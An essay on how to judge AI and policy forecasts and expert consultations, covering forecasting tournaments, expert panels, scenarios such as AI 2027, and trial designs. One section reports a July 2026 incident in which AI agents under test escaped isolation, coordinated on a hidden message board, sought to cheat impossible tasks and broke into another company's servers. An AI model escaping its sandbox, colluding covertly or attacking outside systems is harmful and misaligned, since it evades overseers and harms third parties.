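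By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 forecasting questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares what AI systems achieved with the probabilities people had given those results. Three of the results were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

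| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the probabilities in the table would give Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50 per cent to every question would have given a score of 0.25.

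The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

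Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

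People's accuracy on short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. Governments therefore can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term warnings to believe.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters since summer 2025. Members of the public also answer its questions. The organisers aim to replace overconfident claims about AI with precise predictions useful for policy.

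Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that most forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty, and the other half came from disagreement between experts, which a median hides.

On two questions about AI capabilities, progress was faster than the panel expected. For one, in late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

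The set contained only 15 problems. The median expert expected AI to solve about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a comment on the institute's post, four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. By that count, GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI could already solve. The experts still underestimated the score, but the difference between the 14 per cent they forecast and the 33 per cent GPT-5.2 achieved makes the advance look larger than it was.

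The other question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. In spring 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

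The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a very good professional on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's record on programming tests is a weak reason to suspect that these dates are too late, because a system could pass many such tests and still be unable to do most jobs.

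People disagree about why forecasters keep underestimating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, whose author also helped write a scenario of very fast progress, describes two explanations. One is that all AI capabilities tend to advance together, so dozens of wrong forecasts may be a single piece of bad luck, and people should expect a return to normal. The other is that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters generally start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, but for AI, starting from a theory of what larger models would be able to do may have worked better.

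The tournament's results fit both explanations because its four AI surprises all came from the same few years of progress. Counting them as four independent failures would exaggerate the evidence against the forecasters.

### What precise wording leaves out

To score a forecast, the organisers have to define exactly what counts, and the definition can exclude events very similar to the one people care about. In its survey of May and June 2026, the panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

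Wording can also confuse the people who report the results. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as the chance that it would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) objected that the expected share of panellists choosing a description is different from the probability that most will choose it. Every panellist could expect 23 per cent of colleagues to choose "rapid" while being certain that most would not. The institute later corrected the wording in its paper.

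The panel has ways to collect new issues. Readers can suggest questions through an online form, and participants explain their forecasts in writing. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations to learn why people expected fast or slow progress. Someone could also search the explanations for dangers that no question covered, much like going through the comments of the Japanese respondents who expected a new superconductor.

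### Scenarios from the British government

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government in 2023. It used their input in five scenarios for 2030 and in a related paper on the risks of the most capable AI. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from five important and very uncertain factors: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. GO-Science then scored every scenario on each factor from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

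| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| How open access is | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| How safe it is | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| How much people use it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| How far countries cooperate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Five possible scores on each of five scales allow 3,125 combinations, so these five scenarios are a small sample of the possible futures. The team gave none of them a probability, and expected the real future to contain elements of all five. It also left out any new government policy so that officials could test their own policies in each scenario. This makes the scenarios useful for finding policy pitfalls. For example, an official planning to regulate a handful of large companies would notice that the plan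 fails in the first scenario, where anybody can download a highly capable model.

The team worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and it warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives. If most of the seventy experts worked on AI or AI policy, they may have shared the same blind spots, and the group might not have included, for example, a hospital manager. GO-Science also commissioned a small study of public opinion. It was based on the finished scenarios, so participants could react to the experts' issues but had less chance to raise their own. Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

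### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a far more specific scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. They aimed to predict accurately and to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over in the same way. Afterwards they added a second, more hopeful ending.

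The five authors drew on trends, experience of working at OpenAI, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a tabletop exercise, players act for different sides and respond to each other's moves, as in the war games Schelling defended. Readers can't tell from the number of exercises how often a player did something the authors had not thought of. To credit a plot turn to the players or commenters, they would need to see the earlier draft and know who had objected to it. The authors also invited criticism after publication and planned to offer prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which could bring in people they would not have thought to ask.

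A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong as a whole. If it contained 20 events and each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all 20 happening would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. Pointing to one failed prediction therefore proves little. A fair assessment has to check each event separately and consider which ones almost anyone would have predicted.

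The date in the title has also misled people. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They continue to update their forecasts, including for an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), their expected dates had moved slightly closer, and they were somewhat more confident because their model and evidence had improved.

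These updates concern the pace of progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues could be right about when AI overtakes programmers and wrong about how governments respond, or the reverse. For finding policy pitfalls, the government response matters at least as much as the timing, and it is much harder to express as a date.

### Did the expert surveys find anything new?

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi, the version of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreement, to ask experts how Europe should govern AI. They invited 203 experts in 2024, of whom 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. At least three-quarters of the participants in each round came from universities, European institutions, or think tanks, campaign groups and similar bodies. Two people from industry took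 part in the first round and one in the second.

The researchers took their questions from background reading and tried them out on experts at a round table in Brussels. Participants then rated policies, such as setting up citizens' panels on AI, by how likely and how desirable they were. They tended to think the most desirable policies, including greater participation by citizens, were less likely to happen. They also agreed that whether Europe's AI rules lasted would depend more on enforcement than on technical details or scope.

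This second finding points to a policy pitfall. Legislators could spend years making a law flexible enough for future technology and then give regulators too few staff to enforce it. But the finding came largely from experts ranking and rating options the researchers had already written. The first round also included five open questions and space for comments, and the answers helped to shape the second round. However, Ojanen and colleagues gave participants only a general account of the first-round findings, and seven of the 19 people in the second round were new, so experts had little opportunity to build on a particular remark by someone from another field.

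A much larger survey began with a list of known risks. Peter Slattery, one of the survey's organisers, and colleagues had earlier collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess these categories over three rounds. The experts rated how severe the harm might be over the next five years on a scale from 1 to 5. Between rounds, they saw one another's ratings and reasons.

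| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |

False information came fifth. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

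These percentages are hard to take literally. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 of them at 10 per cent and the other six at 5, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89 per cent. The experts were not asked for their combined estimate, which must be lower because the risks overlap.

The institute's panel gave very different estimates a few months later. Its median expert thought there was a 62 per cent chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 per cent by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability to catastrophe from a single category, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. They also counted intangible harm, which may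 explain part of the gap. Differences in the respondents and the form of the question may explain much of the rest.

The survey can help a government that already has a long list of risks decide which to address first, but it wasn't designed to identify risks beyond the 24 it covers.

### The break-in of July 2026

The attack that became public in July was the work of AI agents, programs that plan and use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI was testing them internally in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, the agents escaped, worked together through a secret message board and entered the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some of them had impossible tasks and were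 looking for ways to cheat.

Four features made this event unusual. No person had told the agents to attack anyone, the attack happened during testing, many supposedly separate agents cooperated, and the victim was an outside company. A specific warning would have included several of these features together.

Expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had given many people reason to expect that AI could carry out such an attack (Barry 2026, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*). Predicting that so many agents would do it during a test, without orders, goes a step further. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, knew when she began that several models were involved, but she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had created some helpers (Cotra 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). The scale was the first of five things she had been very wrong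 about.

One scored question described something fairly close to the attack on Hugging Face. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked 67 forecasters whether a state would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The attack came after that date, and would not have counted anyway because it involved no state.

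| Source | What came closest | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | An AI-enabled attack by a state on infrastructure | Agents acting without orders, testing, cooperation, a company as victim |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 survey | Cyberattacks as a likely route to 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Testing, cooperation, any harm below that threshold |
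| GO-Science, executive summary | Accidents with unpredictable models, and systems too general to test fully | An attack by the models under test |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | A model that might hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped | An actual break-in, and cooperation to cheat on tests |
| Saeri and colleagues | Mass harm from cyber-offence by misaligned systems | Any particular sequence of events |

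Kokotajlo and colleagues came nearest. In their story, a company's safety team discovers in January 2027 that its new model has this ability, but doesn't know whether the model would want to use it. The development path is recognisable, but they imagined an AI trying to survive, while the real agents were trying to do well on their tasks.

The general idea was not new in 2025 either. AI researchers had discussed for decades whether a system might break out of confinement, and OpenAI presumably isolated its agents because someone there had thought of the danger. Similarly, participants in Exercise Alice identified the need for quarantine years before Covid-19. The possibility that agents might find one another and cooperate was less familiar.

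Broad consultation might have helped with that part. People who set the tests knew that some tasks were impossible, and security engineers would have known where isolation usually fails. People who run public websites could have noticed agents' activity on their sites. CBS News reports that OpenAI's agents had begun another message board in May on an obscure German wiki, where researchers later found about 18,000 messages. The institute's panel began its survey on cyber risks the same month. Whoever ran that wiki may have had more useful information about the coming surprise than most of the panel, but an interviewer would have been very unlikely to contact them.

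### Easy hits and missing questions

Forecasters can object that loose matches prove little, because someone who describes enough dangers in general terms can always claim to have predicted what happened. The 24 risk categories cover almost any accident with AI, but they are too general to have shown OpenAI what to check in July.

Scenario writers' reviews of their own work illustrate the problem. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organisation CNA wrote scenarios about cybersecurity in 2025. According to the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (2025), they later concluded that they had correctly expected rapid and disruptive technological change, with AI and computer chips becoming important in geopolitics, but had missed how ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays, would evolve. What they correctly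 expected was so broad that it would have been hard to get wrong, and companies would have wanted to know about the development they missed.

One way to tell real warnings from easy ones is to ask what would have made them wrong. GO-Science's scenario of unpredictable AI could have come true in many other ways even if AI agents had never attacked anybody. A prediction that an AI company would disclose a break-in by AI agents before the end of 2026 would have been wrong if no company had done so.

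Scenario writers can fairly reply that a forecaster can only be right about a question somebody has posed. The Brier score averages over the questions on the list, so a forecaster's score doesn't suffer if the list leaves out the most important event of the year. Excellent forecasts on the panel's questions about deaths, damage and cybercrime losses might still give nobody a reason to look for agents cooperating in a test. The highlights of the June survey contain no question about a break-in by agents under evaluation. Some forecasting website may have asked one, since thousands of questions circulate, but neither the panel's questions nor the RAND question covered it.

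The scenario writers did slightly better than the forecasters on this event. Kokotajlo and colleagues described escape and hacking more than a year in advance, while the forecasters' questions were about other things. But a reader of AI 2027 in April 2025 had no way to know that this passage deserved more attention than the hundreds of other details around it, and the scenario gave no probability to help her decide.

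Accurate forecasts may also be getting cheaper. Astral Codex Ten claims that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, argued from earlier results that people were still ahead, but noted that few of the test's questions had been settled. If AI forecasters do catch up, an organisation will be able to ask them thousands of questions for the price of a few interviews, and will have more reason to spend money on people who can suggest what to ask.

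## How to judge whether consultation works

Brier scores measure the accuracy of probability forecasts, but a consultation produces a list of issues. Reviewers can judge the list by its precision (how much of it turned out to matter) and its recall (how much of what turned out to matter was on it).

### What the first conservation scan can tell us

The first conservation scan's precision was 33 per cent (5 of 15 topics) if only topics with widespread effects count as hits, and 73 per cent (11 of 15) if those with moderate effects count too. Either definition is reasonable, but reviewers should choose one before they know the results.

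Nobody knows what share of important developments the scan caught. If 20 little-known developments went on to have widespread effects on wildlife in those ten years, it caught a quarter of them, but if 100 did, it caught 5 per cent.

Both measures also give every issue equal weight. A list that includes the blocked ambulance lane but misses three complaints about signposts has a recall of 25 per cent, yet it may be all the council needed. A reviewer can correct for this by estimating how much harm each issue did and calculating what share of the total the list covered.

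Medical researchers have long used similar measures to judge diagnostic tests, which they call positive predictive value (precision) and sensitivity (recall). In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004), Simpson, Hyde and colleagues applied them to an early warning system for new health technologies. Its recall was 71 per cent and its precision 14 per cent, so about six of every seven technologies it flagged were false alarms. The wide 95 per cent confidence interval for recall, from 36 to 92 per cent, suggests that very few technologies turned out to matter.

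When the system dismissed a technology, it was right 98 per cent of the time. However, the other figures imply that only about 6 per cent of the technologies mattered, so dismissing all of them would have been right 94 per cent of the time. Simpson and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable. Only one in seven of the system's warnings was right, and whether that is good enough depends on how much effort it takes to check the other six.

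### Making an independent list

Estimating recall requires an independent list of what came to matter, as it would for Japan's surveys. For the road charge, a small team could start compiling this list two years after the charge began. They would go through ambulance records, complaints, court cases and the accounts of care agencies, and talk to people in and around the zone. The council would decide beforehand which consequences count, for example those that cost somebody more than £50,000, endangered someone's health or forced a change to the scheme. If the team finds 12 such consequences and the interviewer had named four of them, her recall was 33 per cent.

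This figure will probably be too high, because interviewers could easily miss the same harms that go unrecorded. For example, housebound people who lose their carers may never complain to anyone.

The team should measure attention separately from effects. It could follow the ten-year assessment of 100 conservation questions, whose reviewers used a questionnaire to rate each question's relevance and counted publications separately. A reviewer of the conservation scans could likewise record the measured effect on species in one column and the number of news articles in another.

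The judges should not include the interviewer, the people she interviewed or the officials who designed the charge. They need to know the subject, since a layperson may not realise that a blocked ambulance lane is dangerous. Two judges should work separately and report how often they agreed. If the dispute is bitter, critics and supporters can agree on the rules in advance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose this kind of adversarial collaboration, in which rival schools of thought stake their reputations on agreed bets.

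### Why a good record can mislead

People hear mostly about consultations that succeeded. Suppose organisers run 50 consultations and each produces 40 issues, 2,000 in all. If one issue in 200 comes strikingly true by luck, organisers will have ten impressive stories even if the method is useless. The best remedy is for organisers to register each consultation publicly before it starts and later publish its full list of issues, however poor it looks.

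Vague issues are also too easy to count as successes. "The charge may affect health services" would fit almost anything that happened at the hospital. Sutherland and Ockendon say that the most successful issues in their scans are often specific, such as lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Organisers can ask each expert to say what would happen, to whom and by when.

Reviewers can measure any vagueness that remains by asking judges to match the council's list of issues against events in another city that had no road charge. If 30 per cent of the issues seem to have come true there, a 40 per cent success rate in the council's own city is weak evidence that the consultation worked.

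Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether consultation works. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Experts do something similar with their own forecasts. *Expert Political Judgment* describes how many of the experts Philip Tetlock studied claimed to have given higher odds to what happened than they really had.

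A dated, sealed list records what people said but not what seemed obvious at the time, so organisers should also ask a few outsiders, on the day the list is finished, which issues they have already thought of. If a reviewer waits ten years to ask whether microplastics were a surprising choice, the people answering will have read about microplastics for a decade.

An issue might also have surfaced without the consultation. If the hospital manager would have written to the council three weeks later anyway, the interviewer gained the council three weeks, which could matter a great deal if officials were about to sign a contract and almost not at all if the charge was two years away. Reviewers can search letters, minutes and newspapers for the first independent mention of each issue and count the days between the interview and that mention. But the manager may never write the letter if the interviewer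 has already called, so a comparison group is better.

Warnings that people heed are the hardest to judge, because a prevented problem looks like a false alarm. The mirror-life warning is the extreme case. Simpson and colleagues point out that early warning systems are partly meant to control how new technologies spread, so they may reduce the effects they predict.

For less drastic warnings, the interviewer can write a conditional prediction, such as "if the charge starts at seven and the shifts stay as they are, cars will block the lane on most weekdays." Another city may later meet those conditions and provide a test. Reviewers can also check individual steps, for example by counting the cars in the car park at ten past seven. This evidence is indirect, but it is better than recording a warning as mistaken whenever the accident was prevented.

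### How a list of possibilities distorts judgment

Consultation can also do harm. Once somebody has described a possibility, people tend to think it more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), explained this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

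*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

People usually judge an event more likely when it is described in detail than in general terms, because the details remind them of possibilities they had forgotten or make possibilities more vivid.

Suppose four scenarios cover everything that could happen to traffic in the city, and each has a support of 3. A person who thinks about all four gives each a probability of 3/12, or 25 per cent. But if the council asks her about a single scenario, she compares it with "anything else". That phrase brings little to mind, so its support might be only 5 instead of 9, and she answers 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. If the council asks four people about one scenario each, their answers add up to 150 per cent.

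Doctors make this mistake with patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each about one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
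| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students gave the man a 78 per cent chance of surviving his hospital stay, and others gave him a 21 per cent chance of dying, which adds up to 99. So people underrate alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply overrating whatever they are asked about.

Another result from Redelmeier and colleagues supports wide consultation. Hospital doctors estimated the probabilities of different diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. Those given two named diagnoses put "none of the above" at 50 per cent. Others were given three more diagnoses, and put those three and "none of the above" at 69 per cent in total, though this covered the same possibilities. The doctors with the short list had given too little weight to the diagnoses missing from it. A council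 that has heard of only two possible problems with its road charge is likewise prone to underestimate the others.

But a longer list can also change a decision even when the facts stay the same. In a further experiment, medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32 per cent did. This shows that an interviewer can influence a decision by choosing which possibilities to write down, though it doesn't show which group was right.

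The effect is sometimes reversed. In experiments by Edward Wisniewski and others, spelling out atypical examples made people think the whole category less likely. If the council asks whether the charge will harm anyone's health, "for instance by delaying a visiting acupuncturist", officials may rate the danger lower than if the question included no example.

Tetlock found that imagining scenarios causes a similar problem for experts on world politics. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists to consider how history might have gone differently. This helped some of them question explanations they had taken for granted. But those who put more effort into imagining alternatives were more likely to assign too much probability to too many of those alternatives. The open-mindedness an interviewer hopes for can therefore lead to bad estimates.

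Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific possibility with everything else. An organiser can also collect issues from one group and later ask another group for the probabilities. If the possibilities are mutually exclusive, the organiser should require the second group's probabilities, including one for "something else", to add up to 100 per cent. Policy pitfalls can usually happen together, so their probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100 per cent.

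### False alarms, delay and divided attention

Suppose the interviewer reports 40 issues and, as in the health system, 14 per cent of them matter. That is about six real problems and 34 false alarms. If each issue takes two days to investigate, the council spends 68 days on the false alarms. The interviews may still be worthwhile, but the council should include those days when it adds up the time they take.

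If staff have only 20 days, they can give each issue half a day. They might check the hospital's car park at noon, find empty spaces and cross the ambulance lane off the list. A shorter list would leave them time to check again at seven. Wintle and colleagues suggest that a busy policymaker may have time for only 15 to 20 half-page summaries.

Waiting also has a cost. If the road charge would bring benefits worth £400,000 a month, delaying it three months for interviews would cost £1.2 million, plus the interviewer's pay. The council can avoid most of the delay by holding interviews while its lawyers draft the scheme. In an emergency, there may not be time for this.

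### How much each kind of evidence is worth

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own reports | Which issues were new to them | Poor memory and politeness |
| A documented change to a decision | That somebody used the warning | The change may have been needless, or coming anyway |
| A retrospective review | How many of the listed issues came to matter | Usually no comparison group |
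| A controlled trial | Whether the method made the difference | Slow, and hard to apply to rare disasters |

Participants' reports are the weakest evidence, but they are useful if someone collects them promptly. If an official writes down the pitfalls she already knows of before reading the consultation's list, hindsight can't change her record. A comment a year later that the interviews were "eye-opening" is mainly evidence that she enjoyed them.

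Wintle and colleagues give a good example of a documented policy change. Australia's government uses an online system that gathers reports about pests and diseases, which registered experts then filter. The system picked up a case of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further reports showed that other closed farms were selling their equipment abroad. In response, Australia required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival. The link between report and decision is unusually clear in this case, but it remains unknown whether the virus would otherwise have reached Australia on used equipment.

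Counting the organisations that work on an issue is easier than showing why they do. In the ten-year review of the first conservation scan, Sutherland and colleagues found that the share of organisations working on a topic had risen for nine topics and fallen for six. A fall might mean that organisations had ignored the scan, or that they had looked into the topic and sensibly dropped it.

Retrospective reviews such as this one and the Japanese counts of realised topics are worth doing because they need few resources and show whether anything on the lists proved real. They can also cover long periods. Tetlock and colleagues analysed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, and the same project includes some that nobody can score until 2097. A few consultations could likewise seal their lists for a generation.

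Researchers have run controlled trials of foresight methods, but mostly to test whether the methods improve answers. One large trial was part of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with a control group, which would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 to 0.19. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the tournament trained some people in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios, which included exploring assumptions and considering best and worst cases.

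These trials show that a foresight method can be tested fairly against real events, using thousands of forecasts. But the organisers supplied the questions, as in the Delphi experiments.

### Turning scenarios into scored questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Tetlock and Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, argue that scenarios give policymakers too wide a view of the future and forecasts give them too narrow a view. They also accept that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away. To combine imagination with scoring, they propose starting with several long-term scenarios and deriving from each a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest which scenario was coming about.

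Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails this test. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested more specific questions for "Triumphant China", a RAND scenario set in 2050. They proposed asking whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its state television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

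A question is useful only if its answer is more likely under one scenario than under the others. Suppose an analyst gives "Triumphant China" a 25 per cent chance, and thinks growth above 10 per cent in 2023 has a 10 per cent chance in that scenario and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. If it happens, the probability of the scenario becomes

(0.25 × 0.10) / (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 77 per cent.

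If it doesn't happen, the probability falls only from 25 to about 23 per cent. China's economy grew by about 5 per cent that year, so with these invented figures the analyst would have learned very little. A cluster needs some questions whose answers are in doubt. It also needs variety, as Scoblic and Tetlock stress, so that one misleading sign doesn't determine the conclusion.

Parts of the proposal have been tried. AI 2027 includes its writers' own dated forecasts of milestones in the story, whereas Scoblic and Tetlock would put the questions to skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute has gone further with a method it calls conditional trees. Its researchers interviewed AI specialists about which nearer events would most change their minds about a distant catastrophe, and wrote questions from the answers. A few superforecasters judged these questions more informative than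 popular ones from forecasting websites. This suggests that interviews can produce useful questions, though the evidence rests on what a small group expected to learn.

In the same way, the council could turn its own interviews into questions for forecasters, such as how many cars will be in the hospital's car park at ten past seven in the first week.

### A trial that could settle some of this

Researchers could choose 30 local policies that are about to begin, such as road charges, school mergers and new rules for landlords. For each policy they would recruit three teams and assign them at random to consult widely, consult narrowly or forecast. All 90 teams would get the same documents, four weeks to work, and enough money to pay for 12 hours of other people's time.

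The team that consults widely interviews 12 people from at least eight fields, one at a time, and brings up earlier answers at the end of each interview. The team that consults narrowly does the same with 12 people from the field that drafted the policy. The forecasting team writes its questions at the start and asks 12 good forecasters for probabilities. Each team then submits up to 20 possible problems, saying what would happen, to whom, by when and with what probability. To test the forecasters fairly on what they do best, every team also answers the same ten questions, which the researchers grade with the Brier score.

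An archivist dates and seals the lists so that the councils can't act on them and spoil the test. Withholding a warning of serious danger would be wrong, so an independent reader should check every list immediately and pass on anything that threatens life or health. The researchers would analyse those issues separately.

Two years later, a panel that hasn't seen the lists records the important consequences of each policy. An editor rewrites all the teams' issues in the same plain style, because an interviewer's anecdotes might reveal where an issue came from, and mixes in some written for other policies. Judges who don't know which team wrote what then match the issues to the consequences. The results might look like this, with invented numbers and 300 important consequences in all:

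| Teams | Issues listed | Consequences found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted widely | 600 | 90 | 15% | 30% |
| Consulted narrowly | 360 | 72 | 20% | 24% |
| Forecast | 300 | 45 | 15% | 15% |

In this example, wide consultation finds 18 more consequences than narrow consultation but adds 240 issues to check. Checking each issue costs £400, so the extra checks cost £96,000, or about £5,300 per additional consequence. That would be good value if a typical one caused £50,000 of damage that the council could have prevented.

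Thirty policies would be barely enough to show this difference of 0.6 consequences per policy. If the difference varied between policies with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.5 either way, so a somewhat smaller advantage could easily be due to chance. The researchers should also publish which issues only one type of team found, because 18 more consequences would matter little if they were all minor, such as complaints about parking.

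If wide consultation did well, a second trial could test whether councils use what it finds. Researchers would give the lists to a random half of a new set of councils, then compare how often each half changed its plans and how much harm its policies later did.
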